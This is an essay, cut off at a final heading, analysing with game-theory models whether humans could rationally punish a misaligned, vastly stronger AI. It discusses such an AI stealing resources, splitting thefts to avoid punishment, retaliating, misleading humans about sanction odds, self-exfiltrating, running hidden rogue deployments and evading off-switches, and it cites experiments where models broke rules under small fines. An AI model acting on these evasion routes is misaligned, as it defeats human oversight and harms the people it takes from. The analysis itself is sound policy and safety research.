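# Whether it is ever rational for humans to sanction a vastly stronger AI

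## What it means to punish an AI stronger than its punishers

Societies discourage theft, fraud and violence partly by punishing them. Courts fine thieves, make them return what they took or lock them up, and the prospect of punishment deters some other people from stealing. This arrangement rests on the rarely stated assumption that the people who punish are, taken together, stronger than the person they punish. An artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, would break that assumption. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying to, and economists, lawyers and philosophers have begun to ask whether humans could ever have good reason to punish such a system after it had harmed them.

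In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that humans could not rationally punish the strongest kind of AI. He models a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, that gives human welfare no weight. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the humans who own it or steal it. If it steals the zinc and is strong enough to undo or dodge any penalty, humans who try to punish it lose the resources they use in the attempt as well as the zinc, while the AI keeps everything it took. Thompson therefore concludes that "sanctioning is never rational in the presence of canonical ASI", where the canonical kind is the unstoppable one that writers on AI safety usually have in mind. He is not pessimistic, however, and most of his paper discusses other reasons why a selfish AI might leave humans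 with something.

His claim is about what benefits the punishers when they punish. Whether the AI would deserve punishment is a separate question, and showing that no earlier threat could have prevented the theft takes further argument.

Punishments that lose money are fairly common. The San Diego Public Library's *Farewell to Fine & Overdue Fees* explains that the library stopped charging a daily late fee in July 2018 because it was spending nearly $1 million a year to collect $675,000. It now blocks late borrowers from taking out anything else until they return the overdue item. The fines might have been worth the loss if they brought books back on time. They did hurt borrowers, since unpaid fees barred up to 40 percent of cardholders in low-income communities from borrowing. Thompson's case is worse, as if the library had spent the same money, collected nothing, and got no book back any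 sooner.

### Sanctions and their aims

To sanction an agent is to make it worse off because of something it has done. Thompson's examples are fines, caps on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and the forfeiture of a bond that the AI had posted for good behaviour. Shutting the system down is also a sanction. Philosophers of law usually define punishment more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) holds that punishment must be both burdensome and condemnatory. The condemnation distinguishes it from a penalty such as a parking ticket, which a city may issue to discourage bad parking or to recoup what it costs. The measures humans might take against an AI are closer to penalties, and they would count as sanctions whether or not the AI can feel censured or is a legal person. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that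 an AI agent that acts in the world will in practice either comply with the law or break it, whatever its legal classification.

Much depends on whether the AI loses anything it wants. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that a competent agent, conscious or not, will refrain from an act if the sanction for it would on balance impede the agent's goal. A penalty that would ruin a person may have no effect on an AI. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent instructed to create conflict treated a report against it as more conflict and carried on.

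The sanction must also fall on the AI responsible, since punishing a different one does nothing to deter the culprit. That AI can be hard to identify because AIs can copy themselves, split, merge and disappear. Arbel and colleagues imagine a federal investigation of a household whose AI assistants had used a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the investigators contact the household, some of the programs involved no longer exist.

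People punish for several purposes, and it helps to distinguish them when the offender is an AI. They may want to deter the offender from doing it again, or to deter others. A victim may want the loss back, and restitution is the part of that loss that a successful sanction recovers. People may also want to disable the offender, as prison does to a burglar while he is inside. Lawyers call this incapacitation, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists do not count it as an aim of punishment. The same sanction can serve one purpose and fail another. Seizing the zinc back restores the victims' loss but leaves the thief free to steal again. Permanent shutdown disables an AI, so the shutdown can deter only other agents.

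Proving that a sanction fails in one respect would not show that it is worthless. Thompson's argument rules out several purposes because it makes a strong assumption, immunity, under which the sanction neither lowers the AI's payoff nor recovers anything for the victims. The sanction therefore cannot provide restitution, disable the AI, or deter it by the penalty itself. The assumption leaves open what other AIs, perhaps weaker ones, would learn from watching humans try to punish it.

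Thompson's test goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who held that a society should admit punishment only "in as far as it promises to exclude some greater evil". Unlike Thompson, who counts only what humans lose by attempting the sanction, Bentham also counted the offender's suffering among the evils. A sanction that fails Thompson's test is therefore unlikely to pass Bentham's.

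### Deterrence and credible threats

In *Conventional Deterrence Redux*, a primer on preventing wars, Mueller (2018) describes deterrence as getting someone not to act because they expect or fear that acting would leave them worse off. It has two main forms. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as when a bank keeps its money in a vault. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but penalizes it afterwards, as when a bus company fines passengers who ride without a ticket. For zinc, denial would mean storing it in a warehouse that the AI cannot open, and punishment would mean cutting the AI's computing power the day after it opens a warehouse.

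Mueller, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, calls disarming an opponent brute force, because it removes the opponent's choice instead of influencing it. An enemy whose tanks have been destroyed cannot choose to attack with them. By the same reasoning, a shutdown that ends an AI's ability to steal is brute force, while the threat of a shutdown is deterrence.

A threat won't deter someone who expects to suffer the threatened harm whether or not they offend. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that sanctions on AI have this problem. Companies would want to turn off or reprogram an AI with the wrong goals no matter how it behaved. The AI would expect this, so further penalties for bad conduct would add little to what it already had to fear.

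A weak party can sometimes deter a much stronger one. During the Cold War, Switzerland and Yugoslavia prepared to inflict heavy losses on any invader. Mueller counts such plans as deterrence by punishment even when the defender has no hope of eventually winning, and he thinks they should work if the attacker expects to lose more than it would gain. But the defender must be able to hurt the attacker, and the attacker must believe it. Thompson's conclusion therefore depends much more on machines being immune to harm than on their being generally superior to people.

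A threat is credible if the threatener would still want to carry it out when the time came. Suppose parents, halfway to the coast, threaten to cancel the family holiday unless their children stop fighting. The threat isn't credible, because the parents want the holiday too. The children can work this out by backward induction, which is reasoning from the last decision to the first. The parents will prefer the beach to the drive home, so they will drive on even if the fighting continues, and the threat gives the children no reason to stop. Thompson's humans are in the same position as the parents. If punishing the AI would leave them worse off than doing nothing, the AI can work out in advance that they will do nothing, so the threat won't deter it from the theft.

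The effect of a delayed penalty depends on the agent's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period later is worth now. Suppose a theft yields 100 immediately and is sure to bring a penalty of 120 one period later. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the penalty at 108, so it does not steal. At 0.8, the agent values the penalty at only 96 and steals. The threshold is 100/120, or about 0.83. More patient agents are therefore easier to deter, at least when the gain comes before the penalty.

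### What "vastly stronger" can mean

All of this applies to human offenders as much as to AIs. How punishing an AI differs depends on the way in which the AI is stronger.

A stronger AI may be better than humans at planning, so that it looks further ahead, predicts what they will do and chooses when to act. Better planning alone need not make punishment ineffective. A chess program that can beat every grandmaster still stops when someone unplugs it, and an agent that clearly foresees a penalty is in one way ideally suited to deterrence.

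A vastly stronger AI may be able to evade the penalty, for example by hiding its money or by spreading copies of itself across the internet (which researchers call self-exfiltration) before anyone switches off the original. Even quite crude computer worms have survived for years on machines whose owners didn't want them, so evasion doesn't always require great intelligence.

An AI might also be able to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein mention cyberattacks, chemical and biological attacks, and drones. The power to retaliate does not imply the power to escape. For example, an AI that ran a city's power grid might be easy to switch off but still able to black out the city first.

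Finally, an AI may no longer need humans for anything, including labour, materials or electricity. This is probably the worst of the four cases for humans, because they would also lose the kinds of leverage that have nothing to do with punishment. Much of Thompson's optimism depends on an odd combination of assumptions. His AI can evade every penalty, but it still wants the zinc that humans produce, and his model gives it no way to retaliate against people who try to punish it.

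Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by how a struggle with humans would go. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, however badly the two sides' interests conflict. Salib and Goldstein put today's AI in this group because operators can instantly turn off GPT-4 if it does not do what they want, so the puzzle about punishing a stronger AI concerns later systems. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity if they chose, and might not need anything from humans or risk anything by attacking them. Moderate-power systems occupy the wide range between these two groups. They are roughly human in ability and have some chance of escaping human control, but could fare badly in an all-out fight. Salib and Goldstein concentrate on moderate-power systems because law can affect them, whereas high-power systems are "too strong to do much about".

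Salib and Goldstein think that even a superintelligent AI might fall short of high power, because humans could remain worth trading with long after machines outdid them at every task. The machines' time might have better uses than the work they left to people.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein leaves out the strongest systems. He writes that strategic models of conflict do not apply when a person treads on an ant-hill, because the losses from fighting shrink as the gap in power nears its limit. Such models describe parties whose best moves depend on one another's, and a walker does not plan around the ants. If the same were true of an ASI, Thompson's models of games between humans and an AI of that strength would not apply. Goldstein's remark seems right about fighting but much less convincing about trade. The walker wants nothing the ants have, whereas a beekeeper, who is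 just as far above his bees in power, leaves them some honey for the winter because he wants more next year.

### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume discussed a version of this problem in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argued that the rules of justice exist because they are useful to people who live together, and tested this by imagining conditions in which they would be useless. In one, humans share the world with a rational species so weak in body and mind that its members could never, however badly provoked, "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment as a matter of humanity, but not justice, and that the creatures could hold no property against their masters: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

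In *Hume on Resentment*, Annette Baier (1980) points out that Hume had left the condition of rough equality out of his earlier *Treatise*, where justice required only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. The condition he added is rough equality in the ability to make others feel one's resentment, which is very nearly the ability to impose a sanction.

Hume's plainest example is the position of humans towards animals. He says Europeans were so superior to the "barbarous Indians" that they were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards them, and threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He also says that in many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery and had the bodily force to keep them there. Yet he says that women, who could not win by force, commonly used social skill and charm to break the men's alliance and share in the rights of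 society.

The philosopher Brian Barry, as Zagorac (2015) reports in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, observed that humans could themselves be the weaker species if they met one with advanced technology, and that on Hume's view justice would then lapse at once, even between humans. Zagorac also doubts that humanity, Hume's gentler restraint on the strong, protects the weak very well, since people feel for distant strangers but act mostly for those close to them. Humans would lack even this protection against a misaligned ASI, because it gives their welfare no weight. But using such complete power can still inconvenience the AI, contrary to what Hume believed about the strong. If it takes all the zinc one year, people may not bother to mine any the next.

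## When a sanction is worth carrying out: the basic game

Thompson first considers a benchmark case in which humans can punish the misaligned AI, before turning to the case in which nobody can. The AI can steal the humans' zinc or buy it with cash, effort or computing power. The humans have a government strong enough to take the zinc back and penalize the AI, but not strong enough to remove its ability to steal, so they have to rely on punishment to deter theft.

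### Trade or steal

The AI moves first. If it steals, the humans see the theft and either sanction the AI or do nothing, and the game ends there.

If the AI trades, it gets E and the humans get B, their gain from honest trade. If it steals and the humans do nothing, it gets S, which is more than E because it has not paid for the zinc, and the humans lose H. If it steals and they sanction it, the AI gets −P. Thompson uses a single number for the humans' loss in this last case, covering both retaking the zinc and punishing the thief. It is useful to split that loss into the part of H they never recover and what they spend on the sanction. Let r be the share of H that the sanction recovers and k what they spend attempting it. A sanction that is certain to succeed then leaves the humans with −(1 − r)H − k.

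Suppose, for illustration, that S = 10, E = 4, P = 20, H = 100 and r = 0.8. The AI's payoffs and the humans' payoffs need not be in the same units, since each side compares only its own.

| Outcome | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff if k = 10 | Humans' payoff if k = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI trades | 4 | B | B |
| AI steals, humans do nothing | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| AI steals, humans sanction it | −20 | −30 | −110 |

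Backward induction starts with the humans' choice after a theft. When k = 10, a sanction leaves them at −30 and doing nothing leaves them at −100, so they sanction. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc, because it would get 4 from trading and −20 from stealing. The humans therefore never have to carry out the sanction or lose the 10.

When k = 90, a sanction would leave the humans at −110, so they do nothing. The AI foresees this and steals, because stealing gives it 10 and not stealing gives it 4. It is no stronger than before, and the penalty would hurt it just as much, but the humans would now lose more by imposing the penalty than by putting up with the theft.

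The threat works only if two conditions hold. First, the AI must do worse under the sanction than by trading (E > −P). Second, the humans must lose less by sanctioning the theft than by letting it stand, so (1 − r)H + k must be less than H, which simplifies to k < rH. In the example, they will sanction whenever k is below 80.

Thompson assumes that the sanction hurts the AI enough to deter it and concentrates on whether humans would impose it. But a sanction can be worth imposing and still fail to deter. Suppose the humans can recover only half the zinc and add no further penalty. With k = 10, they would end at −60, which is better than −100, so they would go ahead. The AI would keep half its loot, worth 5 to it, and would still be better off than if it had paid for the zinc, so it would steal even knowing that the sanction was coming. To deter it, the humans would have to add a fine that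 cost the AI more than 1.

The AI must also know the humans' payoffs. If k is really 10 but the AI believes it is 90, the AI steals because it expects no punishment, and the humans then punish it. The AI ends at −20 and the humans at −30, although both could have gained from trade. A government that loses little by punishing therefore has a reason to show the AI how small that loss is.

### Why getting the zinc back matters

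The condition k < rH does not include P, the size of the penalty. Once the zinc has gone, the humans' reason to impose the penalty is the zinc they expect to get back, and making the penalty more painful gives them no further reason.

If r is zero, the condition becomes k < 0, which no real sanction can meet. In a single encounter, punishment that recovers nothing and prevents nothing leaves the punisher worse off, however weak the offender is. Suppose a man with no money smashes a shop window on the day he emigrates. The shopkeeper could spend $300 to have him tracked down and convicted, and would still have to pay for the glass. People do prosecute penniless vandals, often sensibly, because vandals come back and other vandals are watching, but those reasons don't apply in a single encounter.

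Thompson later concludes that nobody should ever sanction an unstoppable AI, and he attributes this to the AI's strength. An AI's strength matters to the humans' decision because it can prevent them from recovering anything. Poverty or distance can also prevent recovery, so a sanction may not be worth carrying out even against someone weak, like the penniless vandal.

Preventing further harm counts in the same way as recovering past losses. Thompson notes that his model also covers an AI that pollutes while it makes paperclips. Nobody can undo the pollution already emitted, but a sanction that closes the factory in June spares people the pollution from July to December.

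He also thinks the logic extends well beyond zinc, to an AI that wants computer chips, human labour or political power, and to one that gets its way by fraud or blackmail. The inequality carries over to these cases, but r may be very different. The police can return a stolen chip to its owner, but they cannot return a month of work done under blackmail or make a leaked secret secret again. For losses like these, recovery has to mean compensation from something else the AI owns, such as a bank balance or a bond it had lodged with a court. If humans cannot seize any such asset, they are in the shopkeeper's position even if the AI would be easy to punish.

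### Stealing a little at a time

The condition k < rH also implies a minimum size for a theft worth punishing. With k = 10 and r = 0.8, a sanction is worth carrying out only if the humans lose more than 12.5 from the theft.

An AI that wanted 100 worth of zinc could therefore take 10 at a time. Each time, the humans would lose 10 if they did nothing and 12 if they imposed a sanction, because they would spend 10 on the attempt and fail to recover 2 of the zinc. They would therefore not sanction the theft, and after ten thefts they would have lost 100, although they would certainly have punished a single theft of 100. Ten copies of the AI could also take 10 each on the same afternoon.

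The obvious remedy is to treat the thefts as one offence. If the humans waited for the tenth theft, they could spend 10 once and recover 80. An AI that expected this would gain nothing by splitting the theft up. But the humans would have to know which thefts to add together. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty, who are content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes while Betty keeps the proceeds, so the law can deter them only by punishing both. AI copies that care only about the total number of paperclips are like these twins, and it would be right to add up their thefts. But if each copy wants paperclips of its own, the copies are separate offenders, and a sanction on one would not matter to the others.

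The gap would also shrink if small thefts cost less to punish than large ones. If a bank could freeze the AI's account at a cost of 1, and the humans still recovered 80 percent of what was stolen, any theft above 1.25 would be worth sanctioning.

### How much theft to tolerate

Thompson accepts that humans might leave some thefts unpunished. He suggests that the "optimal quantity" of harm from an ASI may be above zero. Countries put up with a certain amount of crime for the same reason, since stamping it out entirely would be too expensive.

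The comparison is with a well-known argument in economics. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished. He wrote society's total loss from crime as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO.

Here O is the number of offences, and D is the damage they do minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting people, p is the chance that an offence leads to a conviction, and f is the punishment for each conviction, measured by what it costs the offender. The factor b converts the offender's cost into a cost to society as a whole. It is about zero for a fine, because somebody else receives the money, and above one for prison, which hurts the prisoner and requires guards and buildings.

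The government chooses p and f to minimise L. Hiring more police reduces the number of offences, but at some point another conviction costs more than the harm from the crimes it prevents, and society is better off tolerating the remaining crime.

Becker's government chooses its policy before anyone has offended and counts all the offences the policy will deter, whereas the humans in the zinc game choose after the theft and count only what they can still save. Becker reports that American police and courts in 1965 spent about $2,000, on average, for each person they arrested for a major felony. At that price, arresting someone who had stolen $1,000 cost twice as much as the victim could hope to get back, but it could still have been a good use of money if it discouraged enough other thieves.

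The theft that humans tolerate in Thompson's game need not be optimal in Becker's sense. When k = 90, they tolerate a loss of 100. If they could have committed in advance to punishing theft, the AI would have traded, and they would have gained B without ever spending the 90. A government using Becker's method would have chosen that policy. The theft happens because the humans' threat isn't credible, so calling the result an optimal quantity of harm overstates how much the humans chose it.

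Becker and Thompson also measure harm differently. Becker subtracts the offender's gain from the damage, so by his measure a theft that benefits the thief does less net harm than an act of pure destruction. Subtracting the gain is at least arguable when the thief is a person. Someone who thinks additional paperclips are worthless would put the AI's gain at zero and so tolerate less theft. Thompson avoids the issue by counting only what the humans lose.

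Becker's rule for fines would make even very small thefts worth punishing. When conviction is certain, he sets the fine equal to the harm from one more offence plus the cost of catching the offender. For a theft of 10 with k = 10, the AI would pay 20, leaving the humans where they started instead of 10 down. But the AI would need to hold 20 where the government could seize it, and an AI that keeps a lot within the government's reach is already fairly cooperative.

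All this assumes that humans notice the theft. If they have to go looking, an effective penalty can weaken their reason to look. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this problem in training, where the penalty for misbehaviour is a change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Stronger penalties discourage the model from cheating, but they also leave the auditor with less to find. Most audits then cost money and find nothing, and some lead to false accusations. If the auditor responds by checking less often, the model has a reason to start cheating again.

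### Whether a misaligned AI would count the cost

These threats can influence an AI only if it treats a sanction as a loss and tries to avoid losses. Thompson argues that it would, because whatever its final goal, it will economize, meaning that it will pursue that goal in the way that uses the fewest resources. An agent that wastes resources achieves less of its goal. He suggests that economizing may be an instrumentally convergent subgoal, one that, like staying switched on and acquiring resources, helps with almost any final goal.

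The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar prediction in *rational agents have universal drives* (2013). He expected autonomous systems to keep looking for more efficient ways to use what they have. A chess robot, for example, would try to improve its search algorithm. He also expected them to try to acquire other people's resources, by methods ranging from trade to theft and murder. Economizing favours trade over theft only when someone has made theft use up more of the system's resources.

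A habit's usefulness to an agent does not prove that the agent will have it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He is mainly disputing the prediction that AI systems will seize power over humanity, and his objection is weaker against the prediction that an AI will save resources. The values that keep him from robbing the bank are ones that the AI in the zinc game is assumed to lack. It is harder to see why a capable agent would pass up a way to get what it wants with fewer resources, unless it had some attachment to the way that uses more.

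Legal scholars disagree about how far this reasoning applies to real systems. Kolt thinks it is unclear whether the threat of confiscation or destruction would deter AI agents, whose motives may be quite unlike those of people and companies. Arbel and colleagues are more confident, because agents already work around other obstacles, for example by moving a job to the cloud when the local hardware is slow. For a penalty to deter an agent, the agent has to know about it.

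Experiments suggest that some current models weigh penalties as costs and others don't. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models choose a supplier of printer toner for a simulated company. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it every time. When the instructions added a $2,400 fine for violations but said an audit was unlikely, it obeyed only 34 percent of the time. With a $7,200 fine and a likely audit, it again obeyed every time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B obeyed the command every time with or without the small fine. GLM 4.7 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did not obey reliably under any wording or any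 level of fine.

Once a fine was introduced, Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as Thompson would predict. But it had already been obeying the rule without one, and the small fine made it comply less. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. A weak sanction in the zinc game at worst wastes money, but it can do harm if a model follows rules only until breaking them carries a fine. The experiment is weaker evidence about how a model would respond to a penalty on itself, since the company would have paid the fine.

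*Law in Silico* (2025) used language models to simulate the citizens of a country. Crime fell steadily as the stated punishment rose from minor penalties to years in prison. A similar doubt applies here, because the models were playing human beings and may just have reproduced what they had learned about how people react to prison.

Some misbehaviour may not be calculated. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided the errors of AI models into a systematic part and a part that varied from one attempt to the next. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the varying part became. A penalty can do little to prevent a theft that an AI commits more or less by accident, though it may still deter the thefts it plans. A superintelligence might have fewer such lapses, but Hägele and colleagues doubt that making models larger will be enough to eliminate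 them.

Even an AI that economized perfectly might break the law. Thompson reasons that a misaligned ASI would follow the law because credible sanctions make trade the cheapest way to get zinc. But the AI would also consider stealing the zinc and escaping the sanction. In the example, an unpunished theft is worth 6 more to it than honest trade, so it would steal whenever it could escape the government's reach at a cost of less than 6.

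## What happens when the AI can evade the sanction

In Thompson's second case, the AI is far stronger than any human government and can "unwind or evade" whatever penalty people try to impose, without losing anything. If the humans do nothing about a theft, the payoffs are the same as before. If they sanction it, the AI still gets S, and the humans lose k as well as H. With the earlier numbers, the AI gets 10 either way, while the humans end at −100 if they do nothing and −110 if they try to punish it.

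Sanctioning leaves the humans k worse off than inaction, however much the AI stole and however patient it is. The same is true when the AI skims, which Thompson also allows and which means taking only part of the zinc. The second case repeats over many rounds, but an AI that loses nothing when humans sanction it has no reason to behave differently in the next round. Inaction therefore dominates sanctioning, meaning that it does better whatever else happens, so "never rational" accurately describes sanctions in this game.

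An AI that can evade the sanction is better protected than the penniless vandal who emigrated. The shopkeeper could not recover anything from him either, but prison would still have hurt him, so he might not have broken the window if he had expected her to pursue him anyway.

### Where the immunity comes from

Thompson assumes the AI's immunity rather than deriving it from the AI's intelligence or resources. This is reasonable because he wants to show that humans might avoid catastrophe even if writers on AI safety are right about how powerful an ASI would be.

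But the model cannot support Thompson's explanation that the AI's strength makes sanctions pointless, because it contains no measure of strength. The AI's payoff after a sanction is −P in the first case and S in the second, and Thompson assumes this change. Someone who thinks a very capable AI would still have weaknesses can accept every step of his reasoning and reject the conclusion for that AI.

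Immunity also requires more than the ability to defeat every sanction, because an AI that loses enough in defeating them would still find theft unprofitable. Suppose a government freezes the AI's bank account. The AI evades the freeze if it moved the money the night before. It unwinds the freeze if it breaks into the bank's computers a week later and releases the money, but by then it has gone a week without the money and used computing power on the break-in. Thompson's AI keeps the whole of S, so it must lose nothing from the delay and the effort. If undoing the penalty reduced its payoff by 7, it would end with 3 from the theft, less than the 4 it would get from buying the zinc.

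### Sanctions that sometimes work

A government may also succeed sometimes, rather than always or never. Let p be the chance that an attempted sanction works. If it works, the humans recover the share r of their loss and the AI gets −P. If it fails, the AI keeps S and may retaliate, in which case the humans lose a further R. The humans lose k whether or not the sanction works.

If the humans do nothing after a theft, they end at −H. If they attempt a sanction, they end on average at

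−H + prH − k − (1 − p)R,

so the attempt is worth making if

prH > k + (1 − p)R.

Solving for p gives p > (k + R)/(rH + R). With H = 100, r = 0.8, k = 10 and R = 50, the threshold is 60/130, or about 0.46.

The AI makes a different comparison. If it is certain that the humans will attempt a sanction, theft is worth (1 − p)S − pP to it on average. It gets at least as much from trade if

p ≥ (S − E)/(S + P).

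With S = 10, E = 4 and P = 20, this threshold is 6/30, or 0.20.

| Chance that the sanction works | AI's average payoff from theft if an attempt is certain (trade gives 4) | Humans' average payoff from an attempt (inaction gives −100) | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | −147 | Steals |
| 0.3 | 1 | −121 | Steals, because it expects no attempt |
| 0.6 | −8 | −82 | Trades |

When p is below 0.20, a sanction is useless, because the AI would steal even if it were certain the humans would respond, and responding would on average leave the humans worse off. In the case of Thompson's immune AI, p is zero.

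From 0.20 to 0.46 the threat is effective but not credible. The AI would buy the zinc if it were sure that the humans would try to punish a theft. It steals because, as with the sanction that cost 90, they would rather do nothing once the zinc is gone. The humans lose 100, and they could have deterred the theft only by committing to the sanction beforehand.

Above 0.46 the threat is both effective and credible. The AI trades, and nobody finds out whether the sanction would have worked.

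In this example, retaliation creates the middle range. If the AI could not strike back, R would be zero and the humans would attempt a sanction whenever p exceeded 0.125. Between 0.125 and 0.20, they would do so even though the sanction could not deter theft, because the zinc they stood to recover would justify the expense. The two thresholds are equal when R is 7.5. The middle range exists only when R is higher, because there are then values of p at which the sanction could deter the AI but the humans are unwilling to attempt it.

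The AI's threat to retaliate must also be credible. Blacking out a city after a failed sanction would use up resources and make no paperclips, so an AI that economizes would do it only for some further purpose, such as preventing a second attempt.

The thresholds also depend on what each side believes p to be, and a superintelligent AI would probably estimate it better than the humans could. Suppose p is actually 0.1 and the humans think it is 0.6. The AI steals, and the humans try to punish it, expecting to end at −82, but on average they end at −147. The AI can also benefit when the humans underestimate p. If p is actually 0.6 and the AI persuades them that it is 0.3, they will not punish the theft.

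### How greater strength moves the thresholds

A stronger AI would usually be harder to catch, which lowers p. It could do more damage in retaliation, which raises R. It might turn the zinc into paperclips before anyone arrived, which lowers r. The effect on P is less obvious.

| Change to the example | AI prefers trade if p is at least | Humans will attempt a sanction if p is above |
|---|---|---|
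| No change | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| R rises from 50 to 200 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| r falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| P falls from 20 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| P rises from 20 to 50 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

R and r affect only the humans' threshold, and P affects only the AI's. So if an AI grows stronger mainly by becoming better at retaliating and at using up what it steals, the humans' threshold rises but the AI's does not. The humans will then become unwilling to punish the AI while punishment could still deter it. A government that is afraid to punish the AI might wrongly conclude that the AI has become immune to punishment.

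Backups are the main reason to expect P to fall. Destroying one copy of an AI that has a thousand others does it very little harm. On the other hand, a stronger AI has more to lose. Thompson expects a digital ASI to be very patient, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. A patient agent loses a great deal from any penalty that lasts. He attributes this long life to backups, but backups also make the AI's future hard to take away. Which effect matters more depends on the sanction. Wiping a server would barely affect an AI with many copies, whereas a permanent cut in the computing power available to all its copies would harm it more the longer it expected to live.

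### Chips, power and workers

Whether a very strong AI would have any weaknesses left depends largely on what it needs to run. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. He asks whether governments could still stop companies from developing dangerous models, but these factories and data centres would also be the obvious targets for a sanction. An AI that needs them would depend on facilities that humans can find.

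The AI would need humans to keep it running until it could supply its own power and chips. At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, imagined in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that every human dropped dead and asked whether AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely. They would need robots to maintain the power stations and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into new chips. She thought AI systems clearly could not do this yet. She also noted that an AI capable of running a power station might still lack the robots to do so if companies had left that work to people.

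In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks AI self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10 percent, and his median estimate is fifty years. Much of their disagreement is about why today's humanoid robots are of little use. Cotra mostly blames their brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks that robot hands are far worse than human ones and that robots break down too often. He also doubts that AIs would know enough, because he thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on the industry's unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by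 trial and error.

An AI's dependence on people gives them leverage only if they can refuse to work. Slave owners relied entirely on the people they enslaved, who could seldom use that dependence as leverage. Lee imagines an AI running a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would not put up with it. But an AI might pay, deceive or threaten them, and Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while still relying on humans for important physical tasks.

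The better argument for immunity is that an AI can be copied. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but can then run on a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once someone has trained a frontier model, other governments may be unable to verify that every copy is gone, and Barnett considers the release of an autonomous model almost impossible to reverse. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability is also falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates he cites. At the slowest of those rates, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train now would take about 40 in five years.

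However, an AI that survives may still lose what it wanted. If it wants to make paperclips, for example, a copy hiding on a few smuggled chips can't run a paperclip industry. Humans might therefore be able to impose a large loss on an AI they have almost no chance of destroying, by keeping it out of the data centres and factories it needs to operate at scale.

Evidence from early 2026 suggests that AIs could hide much more easily on a small scale than on a large one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) examined the AI agents that companies were using internally in February and March, and found that they could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one highly robust. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, they could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active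 investigation, or kept it running if the company had prioritized shutting it down. A sanction against a large deployment was therefore likely to succeed, at least on a company's own machines, where investigators have the advantage. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

How vulnerable an AI is also depends on what people have built. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) notes that many researchers agree an ASI would get round any off-switch, but agree much less on how it would always do so. The paper proposes kill switches on every device, with the security hardware physically separate from the main processor. Some switches would go off automatically if their operators died, since an AI might kill or bribe the people in charge. The paper also proposes a shelter where backups could survive a general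 shutdown. This would make the penalty milder, but it would also give the AI less reason to fight. Under such a scheme, p would not depend on the AI's intelligence alone, but keeping p high would require unbreakable encryption and new hardware almost everywhere, against an adversary that the paper assumes can rewrite any software.

Immunity to sanctions looks plausible for an AI that only wants to keep existing. It looks much less plausible for an AI that wants to use a lot of zinc while humans still run the mines and power stations, though it would become plausible for that AI too if the self-sufficient AIs Cotra describes arrived.

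### The French deterrent

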